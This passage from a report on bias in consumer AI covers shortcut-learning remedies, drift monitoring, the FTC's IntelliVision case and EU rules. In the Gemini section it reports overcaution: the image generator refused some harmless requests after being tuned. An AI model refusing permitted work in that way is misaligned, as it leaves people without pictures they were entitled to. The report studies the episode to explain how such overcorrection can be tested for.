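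Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which turns features into an answer, gave the background too much weight.

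One way to correct a biased image classifier is to keep the rest of the network and train a new last layer on a small balanced set of images that the network hasn't seen. On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method can fail when the right feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the two always occur together in training.

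Retraining only the last layer is less effective against a strong preference learned throughout the network. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet model on images with altered textures raised the share of pictures it classified by shape, when shape and texture conflicted, from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that the method works even on unbalanced data. They varied the balance of the data in both stages of training and found significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. A maker therefore can't expect to fix a shortcut by retraining the last layer on more data with the same bias. However, only the second, smaller set has to be balanced.

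### Natural data, unknown groups and large models

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested these remedies with much less data. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group. On one set of celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.6% to 41.8% with last-layer retraining and to 43.0% with group-robust training.

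Both methods did much better on medical images of follicles, where the bias was natural and the smallest group had 93 training examples. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, and group-robust training raised it to 66.7%. This suggests that the number of counterexamples matters more than whether the bias is natural or planted, although the evidence includes only one natural dataset. The small tests also put both methods at a disadvantage, because they had to reuse images that the model had already learned to classify almost perfectly.

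Not knowing the relevant groups is a bigger obstacle. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that researchers often test correction methods by choosing settings on data where every relevant group is labelled. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings without those labels, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

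Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by the parts a model relied on. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In the worst of those five, only 20% of the images it put in a minority group belonged there. In one set of portraits, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

Rough group labels can still help if they are close to the real ones. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" for the celebrity portraits and added four irrelevant features, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

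*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need group labels. It estimates separately how hard each example's proper feature and misleading cue are to learn, then uses these scores to select training examples. In the paper's tests, ordinary training on the selected examples, in some cases only 10% of the data, outperformed specialised methods.

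Results from small image networks don't always carry over to other tasks. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), where a model assigned codes and more detailed sub-codes, standard group-robust training lowered the two scores by 2.11 and 1.35 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while a modified version raised both by 1.13. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably correct bias either. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), it barely reduced the model's reliance on a planted misleading cue and widened the accuracy gap between images with and without that cue.

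A warning in the prompt is the easiest correction to try on large vision-language models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* told models to describe any misleading features in a photo and then answer without relying on them. On photos with natural shortcuts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Random guessing would score 40.7%. GPT-4o's gain is hard to interpret because the researchers built the test from questions it had got wrong. Some of those errors may have been due to chance, and a second attempt with any change of wording could reverse them.

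### Synthetic data

If real counterexamples are scarce, a maker can generate them. The most successful method in Delzer and Bender's comparison alters each image just enough to change the model's answer. An expert then checks whether the thing being classified has changed. If only a misleading cue has changed, the maker adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

This raised worst-group accuracy on the portraits from 40.6% to 67.9%, far more than the methods that relied on eight real examples per group did. The method had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. But on one set of tumour images it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The experiment also replaced the human expert with a model trained on balanced data, and a maker with a biased dataset wouldn't have such a model.

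*Escaping the SpuriVerse* provides evidence from larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on generated images containing misleading features, then tested it on real photos containing different ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Real photos with new shortcuts | Ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Real photos with shortcuts | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with shortcuts | 78.4% | 67.2% |
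| Synthetic images and ordinary photos | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The gain on new shortcuts is large, though each test used only about 25 real photos. Training also used ten times as many synthetic images as real ones, so quantity may explain much of the synthetic images' advantage.

The researchers suggest that accuracy on ordinary photos fell because some of a model's normal accuracy comes from shortcuts. Another possibility is that the model learned a new shortcut. The most obvious answer was wrong in every synthetic image, so a model could do well by avoiding it, which would hurt its accuracy on ordinary photos. Adding ordinary photos to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

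Synthetic data can also introduce its own biases. Image generators exaggerate imbalances, machine-written dialect can misrepresent the people who speak it, and a model can pick up hidden traits from another model's output. A maker should therefore use real examples for the retest, even if most of the new training data are synthetic.

### Side effects

Choosing a group-robust model can mean accepting lower accuracy under familiar conditions in return for a higher minimum. On Waterbirds, the best group-robust model made more than twice as many errors on average as the best ordinary one (6.5% against 3.0%). Those averages are for a mix in which 95% of birds appear on their usual background. If the mix changes but each group stays the same, the group-robust model's average can't fall below 91.4%, its accuracy on the worst group, while the ordinary model's could fall as low as 63.7%.

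A fix can also harm a group that nobody measured. Zhiheng Li and colleagues, who created the UrbanCars pictures described earlier, found in 2023 that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. A doorbell camera that stops using delivery vans to identify couriers might start using the time of day, and then mistake neighbours who call at noon for couriers. Testing only with the vans removed would not reveal these mistakes.

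A correction can go too far. In the Waterbirds experiment, C = 2 gave similar accuracy for all groups, while C = 4 favoured the small groups at the expense of the large ones. The maker can find the right value only by measuring accuracy on both the small and the large groups.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people. Users soon found that it drew Black and Asian people when asked for German soldiers from 1943. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google suspended the whole feature.

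Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained in a blog post the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Google hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google brought the ability back for some subscribers about six months later, with a newer image model.

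The original aim was reasonable because image generators amplify imbalances. Variety is a sensible default when a request leaves open who should appear, as "a doctor" does, but not when the request is for "a German soldier in 1943" or "a white vet with a dog". The correction would have passed a test that used only open requests. To detect the overcorrection, a maker also needs to test requests that specify a person, place or period, and to count refusals for each kind of request.

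Suspending the feature stopped both faults at once, but it also blocked every harmless picture of a person. Suspending it was sensible while Google couldn't tell which requests would go wrong.

### Choosing a remedy and a retest

According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a robustness fix can worsen accuracy, fairness, privacy, ease of use and cost, among other things. A retest therefore has to cover every group and condition on the maker's list, as well as the one the fix was for. The maker should set the pass mark before applying the fix and retest on new examples, because the examples that revealed the fault may have influenced the repair. If the fix involves retraining, several runs with different random seeds will show whether the improvement is larger than the usual variation between runs.

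| Fault found | Remedy to try first | Retest that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Collect data from many more of its members | Lower error rate for new people from that group, with no other group worse |
| Labels skewed against a group | Relabel with clearer instructions and different raters | Smaller gap when a separate panel labels the test examples |
| A filter removed a group's data | Restore the data and set a new threshold for that source | Higher share of the group in a new count, and fewer errors for it after retraining |
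| A shortcut, with dozens of real counterexamples or more | Balance the groups, or retrain the last layer on balanced data | Accuracy holds when the cue is missing and when it points to the wrong answer |
| A shortcut, with only a few counterexamples | Collect more, and add synthetic ones if necessary | The same test on real examples, plus no large loss on ordinary ones |
| A reward that favours a bad habit | Remove or reduce that reward and retrain | No preference for the habit in paired answers, and fewer cases in new conversations |
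| An image generator that exaggerates an imbalance | Adjust only requests that leave the person open | Varied people for open requests, accurate ones for specific requests, and no rise in refusals |
| Failures in a condition the product can detect, such as darkness | Decline and offer another method, such as a passcode | Fewer harmful errors, with an acceptable share of tasks completed in every group |
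| Serious harm with no known cause | Withdraw the feature or restore an earlier version | The harm stops, and the repaired feature passes every test before it returns |

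## Watching the product after release and checking the maker's claims

Customers, their homes and the software all change after release, so a product that passed every test can still get worse. The maker can monitor for this, but buyers and regulators see much less and have to judge its claims by the evidence it can produce.

### Detecting changed inputs without correct answers

The maker of a smart speaker knows which commands arrive but seldom whether the speaker understood them. It can still compare recent recordings with a reference set from a period when the product worked well. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use two signals that need no correct answers. One is the distance between the average embeddings of the recent and reference inputs. The other is the average entropy of the model's predictions,

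H = −Σ p × ln(p),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. A rise means that the model has become less certain.

Both signals can change when nothing is wrong. After Christmas, thousands of new smart speakers may pick up more children's voices and more requests for music without making more mistakes. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), even detectors that are good at finding shifts tend to raise false alarms when a shift is harmless. Some newer methods instead track how often models that agree on familiar inputs disagree on new ones.

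The signals can also stay the same while the product fails, because in a concept shift the right answers change even if the inputs don't. A change in the inputs is a reason to check more recordings, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

### Estimating errors from a small labelled sample

To measure errors, the maker needs some correct answers. People can transcribe a random sample of commands from customers who have agreed to this, but that is slow and expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more from a small sample by adding an AI checker:

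estimated error = AI checker's rate on all commands + (people's rate − AI checker's rate on the labelled sample).

Suppose the AI checker marks 7% of 10,000 commands as wrong. On 400 commands that people also checked, it marks 6% as wrong and the people mark 9%. Adding this difference of three points to the original 7% gives a corrected estimate of about 10%. The correction keeps the estimate right on average however bad the checker is, though a bad checker adds little precision.

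Each important group needs its own sample, since the overall rate can hide a problem in a small one.

### An alarm that doesn't sound constantly

Weekly checks produce false alarms for the same reason that comparing many groups does, and the same correction works. The maker chooses an acceptable chance of a false alarm for the whole year and divides it among the checks.

Suppose a smart speaker gets 5% of children's commands wrong at release, and its maker decides that anything above 8% is unacceptable. Each week people check 400 commands, each from a different child. The maker accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, or about 0.1% per week. At a true error rate of exactly 8%, a week's sample would have 32 errors on average, and 51 or more less than 0.1% of the time. The maker therefore sets the alarm to go off at 51 errors.

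| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 23 weeks |
| 12% | 34% | 3 weeks |
| 15% | 91% | 1 week |

The rule detects a large rise in the error rate quickly but could miss a small one for months. With 1,600 commands a week, the average time to detect a 10% error rate would fall to under three weeks.

Zhang and colleagues' rule also allows for uncertainty about the error rate before release. It sounds the alarm when

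lower bound on the average error since release > upper bound on the error before release + tolerance.

They calculate the bounds so that the maker can check as often as it likes without exceeding the chosen chance of a false alarm.

In their tests, each time step supplied one correctly labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first test, the researchers gradually added noise to the images a classifier received. The average error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm sounded at about step 760. A monitor using only the labelled examples raised the alarm at about step 800, and one using no labels never did. In the second test, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with 530 using labelled examples alone.

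The unlabelled data therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in one test and an eighth in the other, a useful but modest gain. The researchers had allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays.

Averaging over the whole period since release also hides sudden faults. If a speaker has a 5% error rate for 40 weeks and then jumps to 15%, its average takes another 18 weeks to pass 8%. To catch sudden faults, a maker should apply its rule to recent weeks only.

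### When to roll back

The maker should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Lamaakal and colleagues' system calculates an upper bound on the recent error rate. While the bound is below a set limit, the system makes only adjustments that need few resources. Once the bound passes the limit, the system stops answering doubtful cases or hands them to a person, then restores an earlier version of the model or retrains it.

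Lamaakal and colleagues' system acts unless there is strong evidence that the error rate is low enough. This is much more cautious than Zhang and colleagues' rule, which needs strong evidence that the rate is too high, and it suits a front-door lock better than a music player. In the speaker example, 400 commands would give strong evidence of a low enough rate only if about 15 or fewer were wrong. A speaker with its normal 5% error rate averages 20 errors, so it would fail the check in most weeks. With 1,600 commands, it would pass in about 19 weeks out of 20.

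On a stream of tumour images from different hospitals, the system had no safety violations, compared with 46 for a monitor that only raised alarms. This comparison is unfair because the monitor never acted on what it found. Without the upper-bound check, the system had seven violations and cost about a quarter less to run. All the tests used image collections, not consumer products.

For a smart speaker, the triggers might be:

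| What the maker finds | First response |
|---|---|
| Inputs have changed, but measured errors have not risen | Check more recordings from the new conditions |
| An error alarm for any group soon after an update | Restore the previous version, if it worked better for that group |
| An error alarm with no recent update | Decline uncertain commands while engineers collect data and retrain |
| One confirmed case of serious harm | Suspend the feature without waiting for a statistical alarm |

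Restoring an old version helps only if the new one introduced the fault. If the customers have changed, the old version will probably fail them too.

### Why complaints miss small groups

Complaints are free to collect, but they are a poor measure of who is having trouble. Suppose a smart speaker has a million users, of whom 20,000 have accent B. It regularly fails 40% of them and 5% of everyone else. One in 400 affected users with accent B complains, compared with one in 100 other affected users, because many with accent B have given up on the product or assume it works this badly for everyone. The maker receives 20 complaints from people with accent B and 490 from other users. Even if it could tell which complaints came from people with accent B, the problem would look twice as common among them as among other users, when it is eight times as common.

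Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) warn in *Whose Risks Count?* that databases of AI incidents depend on media coverage and probably under-record harm to less visible groups. A maker can reduce a similar gap in its own records by counting repeated and cancelled commands, and by contacting a random sample of customers who stopped using the product.

### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software that its parent company built into a home security system and a smart-home touch panel. Residents registered their faces and then scanned them to get access. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on "millions of faces". It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market.

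The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disputed IntelliVision's advertising claims in its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. It alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. Ten variants per person would produce a million images, but they would still show only 100,000 people. Variants can add new lighting or angles, but not the range of faces that the advertising implied.

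The evidence on accuracy came from NIST, which tested algorithms that IntelliVision submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The algorithms' error rates differed by region of birth and sex. By December 2023, none were among the 100 best at recognising that two photos show the same person. They did slightly better at searching for a face among many. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that one algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of that test.

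The complaint doesn't give the size of IntelliVision's gaps between groups. It cites NIST's finding that many face recognition algorithms produce more false matches for women than for men, and for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones. A false match on a door lock lets in the wrong person.

IntelliVision had also claimed that a photo or video couldn't fool its software. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't tested enough to support this claim and hadn't compared demographic groups in its tests.

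The FTC announced a proposed settlement with IntelliVision in December 2024 and made the order final in January 2025. The order bans the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company also can't make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing", according to the FTC. Each violation can cost the company up to $51,744. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

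Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, supported the complaint but didn't want it to settle what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that unequal error rates are one possible meaning. Others might depend on the developers' intentions, how carefully they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects real differences. But IntelliVision used the word without defining it, so it needed evidence covering every meaning a reasonable customer might have in mind, including unequal error rates.

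A maker can avoid this problem by making a narrower claim that a tester can check, such as "wrongly rejects fewer than 2% of adults in each of these six groups". No finite test could show that a product has exactly zero bias.

### What companies disclose to investors

The FTC could check IntelliVision's claims against public tests, but most products have no similar tests. Publicly traded American companies must, however, disclose important risks to investors in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that had filed both before and after the incident. In 950 cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) themselves.

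For some types of risk, including discrimination, 55–64% of incidents went undisclosed. Of 82 discrimination incidents whose risk the company hadn't disclosed beforehand, only one led to disclosure afterwards. But for a broader group of harms that includes toxic content and many discrimination incidents, the undisclosed share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then.

However, much of this disclosure is very general. In 2018 a researcher found that Microsoft's face software read more negative emotions in black basketball players than in white ones. The study counts this as a disclosed risk because Microsoft had already told investors that datasets may "contain biased information". The warning included no error rates and named no product, and Microsoft didn't add to it in its next filing.

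A filing can therefore show that a company knows unequal performance is possible, but not whether the company has measured it. If a filing doesn't mention the problem, that is not evidence that the product works equally well for everyone, because filings are meant to inform investors, and a fault that affects few customers may never matter to a large company's finances. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

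### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires the data behind "high-risk" systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Makers must also look for harmful biases in the data and correct them. These rules don't apply yet, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to the dates below.

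| Product | Do the data rules apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Lending app that assesses creditworthiness, or software that ranks job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Toy with AI whose failure could endanger a child, if the toy needs an outside safety assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Smart speaker, photo app or general chatbot | Usually not | – |
| Face unlock that only confirms the owner's identity | Usually not | – |
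| Car | Not directly, because separate vehicle law covers it | – |

Under the amended law, AI used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs outside assessment only because of its radio does not come under the law's data rules. Most of the products in this report therefore fall outside those rules, even if they work badly for some groups.

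A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

The amendments make some audits easier by letting makers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct biases that could harm people or cause illegal discrimination. Makers may do so only if other data wouldn't work, and they must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The law doesn't require these checks for products that aren't high-risk.

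The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can be liable without having been careless if a defect in its product causes death, injury, property damage or the loss of personal files. Discrimination alone doesn't count as damage, so someone whose smart speaker misunderstands their accent probably wouldn't have a claim. A wheelchair user might have one if a car failed to detect them and injured them because its training data lacked people in wheelchairs.

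In the United States, no general federal law requires makers to test consumer AI for dataset bias. The FTC used a ban on deceptive practices against IntelliVision, but that ban covers what companies claim, so it is harder to use against a maker that says nothing about bias. The FTC can also act against careless use. In 2023 it announced a settlement banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, over allegations that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Separate laws cover areas such as credit. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* finds that these older laws still apply to AI in financial services but weren't designed for it, and that new state laws have produced a patchwork.

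### What to ask a maker for

The law seldom requires makers to publish test results, so buyers, journalists and business customers usually have to ask for them. In Consumer Reports' survey of 4,073 American adults, 51% said independent audits would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI. Public audits have also pushed some companies to improve. But a claim that a product has been audited means little without the details below.

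| Ask for | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of any claim such as "fair" or "unbiased" | Which measurement could show the claim to be false | Whether the claim is true |
| Error rates for each group, with the number of people tested | How large a gap between those groups could be | Results for groups nobody tested |
| The number of different people in the training data, by group | Whether "millions of images" means many people or many copies | Whether the product works equally well for them |
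| A test in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer | Whether the product relies on that shortcut | Whether it relies on others |
| Results for the exact version on sale | That the evidence applies to this product | How the next update will behave |
| Forecasts made before the last release, with the actual rates | How well the maker predicts its own failures | Faults it didn't try to forecast |
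| The alarm rule, with weekly sample sizes for each group | How large a rise in errors the maker would notice, and how soon | Whether it would act on the alarm |
| A dated record of past faults, fixes and retests | That the maker has found and corrected faults before | How many it missed |
| An outside test whose sample the maker didn't choose | That the maker didn't pick favourable examples | Conditions the outsider didn't test |
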